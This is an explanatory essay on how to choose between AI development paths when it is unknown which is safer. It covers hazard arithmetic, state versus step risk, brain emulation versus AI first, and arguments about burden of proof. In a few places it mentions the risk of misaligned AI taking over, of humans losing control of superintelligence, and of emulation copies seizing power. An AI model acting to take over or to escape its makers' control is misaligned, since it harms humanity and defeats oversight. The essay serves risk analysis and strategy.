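# Choosing between paths of AI development when it is unknown which is safer

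## The choice, and why the order of development matters

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be developed in several ways. Companies, governments and researchers influence which technologies come first, how quickly the next ones follow, and what safeguards exist by then. A development path is a plan for which technologies to build, in what order and how fast. Nobody knows which path is safest, but people have to choose one because continuing as before is also a path.

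Some steps in AI development cannot be undone. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that with a disaster that ends humanity "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", whereas people have learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and even world wars partly by living through them. Nor can anyone compare the paths by experiment, because nobody can go back and try the other order of development if the first ends badly. Even a good outcome would not show whether the other order would have been safer.

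Several real choices are like this. Researchers could develop whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer) before or after other kinds of advanced AI. Developers could slow down early or late. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) until 2040. A slowdown could also begin later, when researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones. Governments could start with national rules or wait for an international agreement. Bostrom doubted that national laws add much safety if less scrupulous countries press ahead, but he also thought that broad agreement among states takes a long time and is often impossible.

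The order in which AI technologies arrive may matter even if they all arrive eventually. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) gives the main reason: early changes affect who holds power, what tools people have and how well they understand their situation, and therefore the chances of things going well at every later step. On one of its hypothetical paths, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and today's institutions suddenly face superintelligence. On another, AI spreads through the economy first, and people learn by trial and error to handle systems of roughly human ability. On yet another, AI first improves how people find information and coordinate, which could leave them better prepared for what follows or, if it goes wrong, widely misled. These paths are illustrations, and no one has measured how much safer one is than another,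 but Forethought judges the sudden path unusually dangerous.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Not knowing which path is safer can mean facing risk, uncertainty or ignorance. People face risk when they know the odds, as they do at a roulette table. They face uncertainty when they can list the possible outcomes but dispute the odds, and ignorance when their list of outcomes is incomplete.

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. The economist Li Gan collects some of them in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In the AI Futures Project's worked example, there is a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI if development runs at full speed from the automation of software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys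 of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. The questions differ somewhat, but not enough to explain such a large gap. There is no long record of past cases that could settle who is right.

Ignorance is harder to illustrate, because any outcome we can name is one we have already thought of. Bostrom describes a case that comes close, in which Australian researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus for mice produced a mousepox strain that killed every infected animal. His list of ways the world might end also includes "something unforeseen", because it would be foolish to think the list complete.

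Bostrom nonetheless holds that people must act on their best current estimate. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later physics showed that it could not, but he counts the test as a real risk given what its builders knew. In that usage, and in the phrases "existential risk", "state risk" and "step risk", "risk" means danger and does not imply that anyone knows the odds.

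### What makes a step irreversible, and what counts as a catastrophe

A step is irreversible if nobody can later restore the options it removed. Irreversible steps can be good. Creating a superintelligence that reliably serves human interests might be as hard to undo as creating one that does not. Some steps are also harder to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a product from sale, but Bostrom noted that once many parties share a technology, stopping its spread becomes extremely hard.

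The worst irreversible outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that extinction alone is too crude a criterion. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early.

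Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential disaster, even if people go on living comfortably, because it forfeits most of what humanity could have become. By that definition, a permanent ban on advanced technology is a failure. Someone who places less value on unrealised potential can reject this and treat a permanent ban as one more path, with its own dangers and benefits. A temporary delay raises no such problem unless it becomes permanent.

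### The arithmetic of hazard

To compare fast and slow paths one needs a way of adding up danger over time. The standard tool is the hazard: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Multiply each period's hazard by the length of the period, add up the results, and the total is the cumulative hazard, H. The probability that a catastrophe happens at some point in the whole span is then

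P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. The formula follows from multiplying survival chances. If the hazard is λ, the chance of getting through a very short interval dt is 1 − λdt, and the product of all these factors over the whole span approaches e^(−H). Gan gives an example: a hazard of 0.01 a month, kept up for a year, makes H = 0.12 and P = 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The answer falls a little short of 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once.

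The difference between the cumulative hazard H and the chance of catastrophe P hardly matters when both are small, but it does when they are large. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to H = 1.39. Safety work that halves H lowers the chance of catastrophe to 50 percent, whereas halving P would lower it to 37.5 percent.

The formula also implies that standing still is unsafe in the long run if it leaves the hazard fixed at any level above zero. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) stress in *Existential Risk and Growth*, such a hazard adds up without limit, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. At a hazard of 0.01 a month, the chance of surviving fifty years is about a quarter of one percent. Humanity has a long future only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough that its total over time stays finite.

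### State risk and step risk

Whether a slower path is safer depends on whether the danger is a state risk or a step risk, a distinction Bostrom drew in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up with the time spent in a condition, while step risk comes from making a transition, however long the transition takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as its example of state risk. Without any effort to deflect them, a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because another year has passed. The usual example of step risk is the creation of the first superintelligence. Most of the danger comes with the event, and waiting longer beforehand does not by itself make the event safer.

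Gan applies the distinction within AI development. A model already in use creates state risk, since each further month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, creates step risk. Let F stand for capability, running from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. With no pauses and no safety research, the cumulative hazard is

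H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Here h(F) is the hazard per month of operating a model of capability F, t′(F) is the number of months spent per unit of capability gained, and k(F) is the hazard per unit of capability gained. Speed appears only in the first integral. A slower path increases t′(F), which raises state risk but does not change the step integral.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose state risk is 0.01 a month, the steps add 0.50 in total, and a fast path takes 18 months while a slow one takes 36.

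| Path | State part | Step part | H | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 49% |
| Slow, extra time wasted | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 58% |
| Slow, extra time halves the step part | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 46% |

The 18-month delay adds 0.18 of state risk. The slow path is therefore more dangerous unless people use the extra time to cut step risk by at least 0.18, a 36 percent reduction.

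*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes two ways the extra time can help. People can learn how dangerous the technology is, and they can reduce the danger, through safety research or through laws and institutions that take time to build. Both require work, so a pause in which developers neither study their systems nor improve their safeguards only postpones the step.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner take this reasoning further than most advocates of slowing down would like. They show that if the hazard depends only on the level of technology, moving faster through the dangerous levels either reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged, because less time passes at each. If the danger comes from a fixed series of risky experiments, doing them all sooner does not change the risk. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and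 may easily be high.

Their 2024 draft also contains the case in which this fails. The hazard is the product of two terms: technology, which grows as (1 + t)^k, and a safety term, which shrinks with time as (1 + t)^(−2), however fast technology advances. At k = 0.5, the cumulative hazard over the whole future is 2, which leaves about a 14 percent chance of survival. At k = 1 or above, it is infinite and survival is impossible. So the disagreement depends largely on whether protection improves with time or with technology. Laws and public understanding probably depend a good deal on time. Safety research depends on both, since some of it can't be done until the systems it is supposed to make safe exist.

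McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimated how delaying superintelligence would change the total risk. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add roughly 0.0001 of a percentage point a year, too little to justify hurrying. Other human technologies might justify it, because a delay also gives people more time to develop synthetic biology or molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) without a superintelligence to help contain the dangers. On McAleese's figures, delay stops reducing the total risk once those other dangers add more than about one percentage point a year. The figures are guesses,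 as McAleese says, and they leave out the state risk of AI models already in use, which matters much more now than it did in 2022. The method of comparing a year's gain in safety with a year's added exposure does not depend on these figures.

### Speeding up the protective technologies

So far we have assumed that all technologies develop at one speed. But people can speed up some and slow down others, and Bostrom argued in 2002 that most of their influence comes from doing so. Outright bans on commercially valuable technology tend to be evaded, and for something like a self-replicating weapon a single violation could be fatal. It is easier to change the rate and order of development. He called this policy differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Vaccines, sensors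 and protective gear should come before the means of engineering new pathogens become widespread, and defences against nanotechnological weapons should come before many states can build them. The aim is to lower the step risk before anyone takes the step.

The policy requires only judging which technologies protect and which endanger, not forecasting dates, but even that judgement can be difficult, as Bostrom's own views on superintelligence show. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence early, because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and superintelligence could then help with other threats. Nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer if it came first. He allowed a possible exception if brain emulation turned out to be the better route, since nanotechnology would make emulation much easier. By 2014 he was more cautious. *Superintelligence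 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his book, reports his view that faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad on balance, partly because it brings machine intelligence sooner. One of the summary's discussants attributes this view to a judgement that the state risk of waiting is low compared with the step risk of AI. Someone who judged the state risk to be the greater of the two would again class superintelligence as a protective technology.

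### A simple case: order A and order B

A simple example shows how ignorance about the right order affects a decision. Humanity can develop two technologies in either of two orders, A and B. Exactly one of the orders ends well. Nobody has any evidence about which, and each has a 50 percent chance. Success is worth 100 and failure, an existential catastrophe, is worth 0. Once development starts, nobody can switch orders.

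The numbers 100 and 0 are only an arbitrary scale. "Exactly one ends well" matters more because it is an assumption about the world. Two orders allow four possibilities: both end well, both end badly, only A ends well, or only B does. The example excludes the first two. If instead each order had an even chance of ending well, independently of the other, each possibility would have a probability of 25 percent, and half the time the choice between A and B would make no difference.

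The assumption that exactly one order ends well also affects what people can learn. Under it, proof that A is dangerous is proof that B is safe. Without it, evidence that A is dangerous may also be evidence that B is. For instance, A may look dangerous because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, whichever technology comes first. In that case the sensible response might be to choose neither order yet.

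## Comparing two orders: brain emulation first or AI first

In the example of orders A and B, nobody had evidence about which was safer, but in practice people usually have some, even if it is weak and points both ways. Whether whole brain emulation should come before other advanced AI is a useful test case because researchers have argued about it for more than a decade and have spelled out most of the considerations. Their method, which also works for other orders, is to list the dangerous transitions on each path, estimate the risk of each transition, and then ask how a push towards one path changes the chances of ending up on another.

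### Three routes to human-level AI

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most or all intellectual tasks. Programmers could build AGI from scratch, for instance by extending today's machine learning. They could study the brain and borrow some of its main features to make brain-inspired, or "neuromorphic," AI. Or they could scan and emulate a particular person's brain.

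An emulation has to reproduce the causes of a person's behaviour as well as the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write convincingly like that person, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not.

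Eth draws a J-shaped curve of expected safety against resemblance to the human brain. Safety falls at first because brains are messy, so the more an AI resembles one, the harder it is to align, that is, to make it pursue the values its developers choose. Safety rises again near the other end because a close enough copy of a person already has that person's compassion and other values. Brain-inspired AI sits at the bottom of the curve, as messy as a brain but without a person's values. Bostrom also ranked it as more dangerous than either emulation or AI built from scratch. The curve is based on judgement rather than measurements, but it explains why the dispute is about more than those two options, since people who aim for emulation may end up with brain-inspired AI.

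### The case for emulation first

Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presented joint work with Carl Shulman, made an early version of the case for emulation first. Salamon argued that people know roughly what humans are like, so they could design safeguards for emulations before any existed. But she did not think a world of emulations would be stable. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can do it faster. Emulations can also be copied and altered, so a group of copies might seize power, or competition might gradually erode the values people wanted to keep. She asked whether developing emulations first would still make a good outcome more likely in the period that followed.

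She thought it probably does, and her most striking reason was lead time. Suppose one country is four years ahead of its nearest rival, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If it develops emulation first and can run emulated researchers a thousand times faster than human ones, its four-year lead gives them four thousand years of working time to design safety measures. Computers would also seem slower to these researchers, which would make it easier for them to keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

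Eth also gives reasons to think the arrival of emulation would be fairly safe. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about detecting antisocial tendencies in human minds, and brains tolerate small errors. One more mind of human ability is also unlikely to take over a world that contains billions of them, whereas the first AGI built from scratch might be far more capable than any human. Afterwards, emulations of able and ethical people could work on the harder problem of AI alignment. If they failed, Eth argues, ordinary humans would have been even less likely to succeed.

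The case for emulation first is weakest on the question of who gets copied. Eth uses a scenario from the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which market forces select emulations for profitable work rather than for ethics. Hanson expects them to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, all of which would help. But he also expects a much more competitive economy, and Eth concedes that this could tighten the race to build AGI.

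*Superintelligence 27* reports that Bostrom was less impressed by emulation's supposed advantages. People understand humans better than they understand AI, but they have less idea how a modified emulation would behave, and developers can design an AI to be understandable. Capturing a person's values may require a more exact copy than capturing the ability to do useful work, and humans are often not very nice anyway. Emulation might lead to a slower rise to superintelligence, which would make control easier, but Bostrom was unsure that it would. A slower rise would also make it more likely that several rival powers emerge with none in charge, which he thought was a bad outcome.

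Computer security also matters, since anyone who breaks into the computers running emulations might be able to steal or alter the emulated people. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that developing emulation openly would make it safer if those computers can be kept secure, and might make it more dangerous if they can't.

### The arithmetic of two transitions

If emulation comes first, AI built from scratch still follows, because the design of the human brain limits what emulations can become. The emulation-first path therefore involves two dangerous transitions, while the AI-first path involves only one, assuming a superintelligence that turns out well can manage the later arrival of emulation. Bostrom leaned towards AI first partly for this reason.

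Some invented numbers show how much the second transition matters. Suppose AI first carries a 20 percent risk of existential catastrophe. On the other path, suppose emulation carries 5 percent and the later transition to AI carries 15 percent, less than 20 because emulations help. Humanity has to survive both, so the total risk is

1 − 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.1925

or 19.25 percent. Each transition on the emulation path is safer than the single transition on the other, yet the whole path is only three-quarters of a percentage point safer. And these are step risks only. Any state risk from the years between the two transitions would come on top.

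The two paths are equally dangerous when the AI transition that follows emulation carries a risk of about 15.8 percent, since 0.80 / 0.95 is about 0.842. Emulations must therefore reduce the 20 percent risk of the AI transition by about a fifth to offset the risk of their own arrival.

*Superintelligence 27* lists several reasons to think that developing emulation first could make the later arrival of AI safer. That arrival should be less explosive in a world where fast digital minds are already common. The control problem, keeping a superintelligence acting in its makers' interests, is probably easier when the overseers are closer to the AI in ability. The leading project could also extend its lead, as Salamon argued. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that the balance is unclear once the second is added. The invented numbers also leave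 the balance unclear, because the difference they give between the two orders is far smaller than anyone's uncertainty about the inputs.

### When a push for emulation produces something else

The calculation so far assumes that people who pursue emulation will achieve it. Bostrom pointed out in his book that they might get brain-inspired AI instead, because knowledge of how the brain works becomes useful to AI developers well before anyone can copy a whole brain faithfully. He went further in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, where he wrote that emulation efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI". Salamon saw the same difficulty. Emulation needs better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which also speed up brain-like AI.

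To include this in the example, let n be the chance that a push for emulation produces brain-inspired AI first, and suppose brain-inspired AI carries a 30 percent risk. The risk of pushing is then

0.30n + 0.1925(1 − n)

which reaches 20 percent at n = 0.0075 / 0.1075, or about 7 percent. If the chance of spillover is higher than that, trying for emulation is more dangerous than leaving it alone, even though emulation first is the safer order.

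The 7 percent threshold depends heavily on how much emulations would help with the later AI transition:

| Risk of the second transition | Total risk if emulation comes first | Highest acceptable n |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19.25% | 7% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 35% |
| 5% | 9.75% | 51% |

Someone can accept an even chance of spillover if they expect emulated researchers to make AI much safer, but almost no chance if they expect only modest help.

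Eth accepts the problem and supports speeding up emulation only if this does not make brain-inspired AI more likely to arrive first. He thinks one technology could meet this condition: tiny probes that record what happens inside living neurons. In his view, emulation needs that detail because much of the brain's information processing takes place inside cells, whereas brain-inspired AI can manage with general principles. Newer evidence supports his claim that emulation needs better recordings more than it supports his proposal for getting them. Zanichelli and colleagues find that researchers can map the structure of ever larger brains but will remain unable to record most of their individual cells for the foreseeable future, so recording is the missing piece. But most recent progress in mapping has come from slicing and imaging dead brains, and according to *Will whole brain emulation matter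 for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, there are fundamental physical barriers to scanning a living brain in enough detail.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* (2026) is much more pessimistic about spillover. It agrees that a true emulation would be very valuable and probably worth its risks, but argues that researchers would first learn to emulate parts of the brain, such as the way a neuron changes over days as it learns. Any partial result good enough to bring emulation close would also be good enough for AI companies to use. Solving nearly all of the problem would be great, but solving between 5 and 95 percent of it would be quite bad, and a research programme that makes progress is much more likely to stop in that range.

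The post also considers ways around this. A single secret project could in principle develop a full brain emulation, but the author doubts that it could keep its methods and staff from spreading over the many years required. Researchers could copy only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out learning. The result might behave like a person for half a minute, and would then be about as useful as existing language models. Or they could use machine learning to fill in whatever they can't measure. That would tend to produce something more capable but less human, which would weaken the reason for trusting it, namely its resemblance to a human.

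Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, mostly agrees about projects that aim at emulation in general, but he makes an exception for mapping the brain's wiring. He sees how the cortex learns as the dangerous secret, and he thinks small laboratory studies already reveal most of what a large wiring map would show about this. The map could help more with the parts of the brain that produce innate drives such as compassion. AI developers don't need to understand these parts to build AGI, but studying them might teach alignment researchers how to make AGI kind. The post's author replies that people have often defended risky research by saying it would do little harm and greatly improve safety, with bad results, and that funders have been unable to tell the good cases from the bad ones in advance.

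That exchange is a reason not to treat n as one number for all brain research. The judgement also depends on a person's wider strategy. Someone who mainly wants to delay AGI will object to almost any spillover, while someone who expects AGI to arrive anyway will accept a little spillover in return for progress on alignment.

### The safer order and the effect of extra effort

Salamon and Shulman distinguish between whether it would be safer for brain emulation to come first and whether anyone could make that happen. The first question concerns conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe given that a certain technology arrives first. The second concerns marginal effect, the difference that one more researcher or one more million dollars makes. People often answer the first question and then act as if they had answered the second. Salamon said she was least certain about the second.

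With the same invented numbers, suppose some extra effort makes emulation one percentage point more likely to come first and AI built from scratch one point less likely. The risk is 0.75 of a percentage point lower if emulation comes first, so the overall risk falls by a hundredth of that, or 0.0075 of a point. Now suppose the effort also shifts a tenth of a point of probability from AI built from scratch to brain-inspired AI. Brain-inspired AI is ten points riskier, so the overall risk rises by a thousandth of that, or 0.01 of a point, and the effort does more harm than good. Each point of probability that brain-inspired AI gains cancels the benefit of about thirteen points gained by emulation.

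Bostrom's advice was conditional in a similar way. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thought promoting emulation looks better to someone who

- is pessimistic about humans solving the control problem;
- worries less about brain-inspired AI, a second transition and a world of rival powers;
- expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time;
- wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

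The first two conditions concern the risks on each path, and the third concerns whether effort can change which technology comes first. If AI is far ahead, no realistic push for emulation will reverse the order. If emulation is far ahead, it will come first anyway, and Bostrom notes that hurrying it would be counterproductive because it would leave less time to work on the control problem.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

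Brain emulation is now far behind AI, if the two were ever close. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first complete map of a worm's nervous system to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But no method has yet recorded every electrical spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and no one has faithfully emulated even the worm, whose wiring researchers have known for nearly four decades.

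In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons optimistically estimates that the first human brain emulation could arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, if researchers first succeed with a much smaller brain. He allows for an error of 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also says "likely a few decades away". *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, and concludes that the timelines for AGI and emulation barely overlap. Developers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, while spending on emulation is probably in the low tens of millions. Bostrom's third condition therefore fails, and the question of whether to develop emulation before AGI has largely lost its practical importance.

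The memo also weakens the case for emulation on cost and speed. It estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. All the chips have to synchronise after every tiny step of the simulation, so with current connections between them an emulation could think at most about five times faster than a human. At that speed Salamon's four-year lead becomes twenty years of working time instead of four thousand. Twenty years would still be valuable, but at those prices only a few researchers could have them. Better hardware or a simpler model of the neuron could improve these figures, but nobody yet knows how much detail the model can safely leave out.

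Eth's argument about values looks weaker too. He thought it would be a "Herculean task" to explain fairness or happiness to an AI built from scratch. The memo points out that language models trained on human writing already contain a rich model of human values. That answers only part of Eth's worry, because an AI can know what people value without caring about it, but it removes one advantage that emulation seemed to have in 2017.

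Brain emulation could still have a later and narrower role if governments halted AI development at about human level, before superintelligence. The memo estimates that AI of that level could help produce an emulation in six months if everything went right, and more realistically in over a year, since neurons take months to grow in the laboratory and researchers would want to test the method on mice before destroying a human brain to scan it. Salamon had already raised the idea of using a limited AI to develop emulation and then using emulations to develop more advanced AI, but this plan works only if the halt lasts long enough.

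Would money spent now help with that? The memo's answer separates conditional risk from marginal effect very clearly. It assumes, generously, that emulations could reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points if they arrived before such a halt broke down. It gives a 1 percent chance to a world in which emulations are useful and countries agree to a halt. Spending $100 million before AGI would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 of a month, and the memo puts the chance that this makes the difference at 0.3 percent. The benefit is therefore

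0.10 × 0.01 × 0.003 = 0.000003

or three in a million. All the inputs are guesses. Still, one would have to raise several of them a great deal before the result came anywhere near the 10 points at the start of the calculation.

The same memo estimates that the $100 million would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed so little to recent AI. Sussillo (2026), in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, also describes the two fields as having gone separate ways. This is compatible with the warning that emulation research is harmful by default. Its author agrees that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, but thinks the danger comes later, when the research gets close to succeeding. A small programme may therefore have little effect in either direction, while a large one that is close to success could still be dangerous.

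Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that the company Flourish has raised $500 million to reverse-engineer real neurons and build AI that needs far less power. Such a company would be quick to use whatever emulation researchers discovered, which makes spillover more likely. But if Flourish or someone else works out the brain's learning methods first, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* allows, an emulation project would have few dangerous discoveries left to make public, and the case for racing to finish one would improve.

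### The order of AI technologies

Emulation is so far behind that the more practical question is which AI technologies should come first. The 15 percent in the example is lower than 20 because the first transition changes the conditions for the second. Forethought cares about the order of changes within AI for the same reason.

Forethought thinks people can influence this order to some extent through differential technological development. They can also leave the order alone and try to make an early transformation go well. One reason to concentrate on early transformations is that only people alive before the first one can work on it, while later people can work on later ones, probably with much help from AI. Forethought therefore treats forecasts of what comes first as at least as important as forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

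One objection is that AGI may come too quickly for any of this to matter. If AI has little effect until a sudden breakthrough, preparing directly for superintelligence is the better use of effort. Forethought does not think this objection is clearly wrong, but it thinks today's AI is already close to being able to drive large changes, and it notes that technology rarely advances in a single large jump.

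Nobody has quantified the risks of these paths, but the arithmetic of two transitions also applies to them. Suppose AI tools for coordination carry a 2 percent risk, perhaps because governments or companies use them to mislead people on a large scale. If superintelligence without these tools carries a 20 percent risk, the tools must reduce that risk to below 18.4 percent to be worth developing first. They could also increase it. Forethought warns that rapid economic growth might make societies richer and more willing to pay for safety, or might leave many people unemployed and a small elite making decisions in secret.

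Spillover is again the hardest part to judge. An AI that helps governments negotiate has to understand complicated situations and plan ahead, which are also useful abilities for building superintelligence. Forethought therefore recommends speeding up changes that are less central to progress towards superintelligence. Eth set much the same condition for emulation, but it may be harder to meet here because developers often build such tools on the general-purpose models they are racing to improve.

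## What follows from not knowing which path is safer

Nobody has measured the risks of brain emulation, of AI tools for coordination or of a sudden jump to superintelligence, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. Many of them use an argument from ignorance, which infers that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. In the debate over AI it takes four forms:

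- Nobody has proved that advanced AI is dangerous, so developers should go ahead.
- Nobody has proved that it is safe, so they should stop.
- Nobody can tell which path is safer, so people should keep to the default.
- Nobody can tell which path is safer, so the choice makes no difference.

None of these conclusions follows from ignorance alone. Largely the same lack of evidence keeps anyone from proving that AI is dangerous or that it is safe, and it can't justify both going ahead and stopping. But people who argue this way usually rely on a further premise, such as that most technologies turn out well or that a mistake in one direction would be much worse than a mistake in the other, and the disagreement tends to be about that premise.

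### Cowen's case for going ahead

The best-known case for going ahead under uncertainty comes from the economist Tyler Cowen, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Cowen argues that nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of a radically new technology. No one had any real idea what printing or fossil fuels would lead to when people began using them. He therefore declines to answer predictions of an AI catastrophe with predictions of his own. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including one in which AI destroys humanity. He concludes that people should "take the plunge".

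Cowen's strongest argument is that staying where we are is not an option. This is his reply to critics who ask whether anyone would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Most Americans alive today have known only American dominance and an absence of radical technological change. He thinks that dominance is under strain and that radical technological change is returning, so people will face radical uncertainty soon anyway. The proper comparison is then between an unpredictable future with the benefits of AI and one without them. AI might also help with other existential risks. And he doubts that countries could agree to wait, so waiting might only give China the lead. He still supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

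Cowen also distrusts long arguments about doom. It is easier to describe destruction than to picture a working future society in detail, so people who reason about AI from scratch tend to become more pessimistic the longer they go on. Ben Garfinkel has similarly noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He thinks it can be reasonable to give a possible threat to human survival something like a 10 percent chance on first hearing of it. If closer study usually brings such figures down, the threats nobody knows how to study will still be rated among the most likely.

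That does not make the 10 percent too high, though. Suppose full knowledge would lower the figure to zero nine times out of ten and raise it to 100 percent the other time. Then 10 percent is the right figure until we have that knowledge.

### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to conclude that something will be fine because we have no idea how it will go. Alexander put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33 percent, so he agreed that things would probably turn out well, but he objected to the reasoning and tried three ways to supply its missing step.

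Alexander argues that we shouldn't assume by default that AI is low-risk just because new technologies rarely kill everyone. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by the lack of any record of past starships. People can look for comparable cases, but they will find several sets, which suggest different levels of risk. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed humanity. But each time a more intelligent species has emerged from an earlier human ancestor, Alexander says, it has wiped out its predecessor. Anyone who prefers one of these comparisons has to argue for it, and he finds no such argument in Cowen.

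Counting possible futures gives the probability of extinction only if those futures are equally specific and equally likely. Someone might list a hundred futures, only one of which is extinction, and put its chance at about 1 percent. But anyone can lower that figure by inventing more stories, such as ones in which aliens are scientists, traders, missionaries or long dead.

The remaining possibility is a rule that treats an unproven danger as zero. Alexander compares this with the start of the Covid pandemic. As he tells it, doctors looked for studies showing that the new coronavirus spread between people, found that nobody had done one, and told the public there was no evidence that it did, although there was no evidence against it either.

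Alexander is right about all three, but he does not discuss Cowen's point that the present situation is ending anyway, which doesn't depend on any of them. On that reading, Cowen is comparing several uncertain options and choosing the one with the largest visible benefits. This is a respectable argument, but it assumes that AI doesn't add more danger than it removes, which a radical agnostic can't know. Cowen says he expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, but he also says nobody can make that kind of forecast. His point also doesn't settle how fast to develop AI, because a slow path leads away from the present situation too.

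The same problem arises on both sides. People who call all forecasts of AI risk worthless sometimes make one themselves by claiming that regulation would make the risk worse.

The philosopher Toby Ord described a related mistake in a July 2026 interview. He thinks "we don't know" is the best short summary of when transformative AI will arrive, and his own 80 percent range runs from about three years to more than a hundred. But he worries that a government minister who hears this will take it as permission to assume whatever is convenient, as long as some expert finds it credible. He compares the situation to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. Because the town doesn't know the date, it should prepare for both possibilities. It should have an evacuation plan ready in case the eruption comes soon, and also start on earthworks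 to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them.

This works well for the volcano because the town can afford both measures and neither interferes with the other. People can also combine some preparations for AI, such as building institutions and improving emergency plans. But they have to choose which of two technologies to develop first, because they can't develop them in both orders.

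### Who has to prove what

"Go ahead until someone proves danger" and "stop until someone proves safety" make more sense as rules about the burden of proof than as claims about what is likely. Such a rule settles who must provide evidence and what happens if they can't. A judge who presumes a defendant innocent may privately think him guilty. The presumption exists because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go.

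People disagree about who should bear the burden of proof on AI risk. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, puts it on those who fear that AI will destroy humanity. He thinks they need a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, put it on the sceptics and ask them to explain how humanity would survive. Those explanations may sound speculative too, as stories about AI destroying humanity do. Ord puts it on the developers, because people who impose enormous risks on strangers normally have to meet a high standard of evidence.

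To choose between these rules one has to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose a catastrophe costs 100 and stopping unnecessarily costs 10. If p is the chance that going ahead ends in catastrophe, and if stopping would prevent it, stopping is better when

100p > 10(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 9 percent. If an unnecessary stop costs 50, the threshold rises to 33 percent. Cowen's concern about freedom and state power is in effect an argument that the cost of stopping is higher than people think. That is a perfectly good kind of argument, but it concerns costs and doesn't show that the danger is small.

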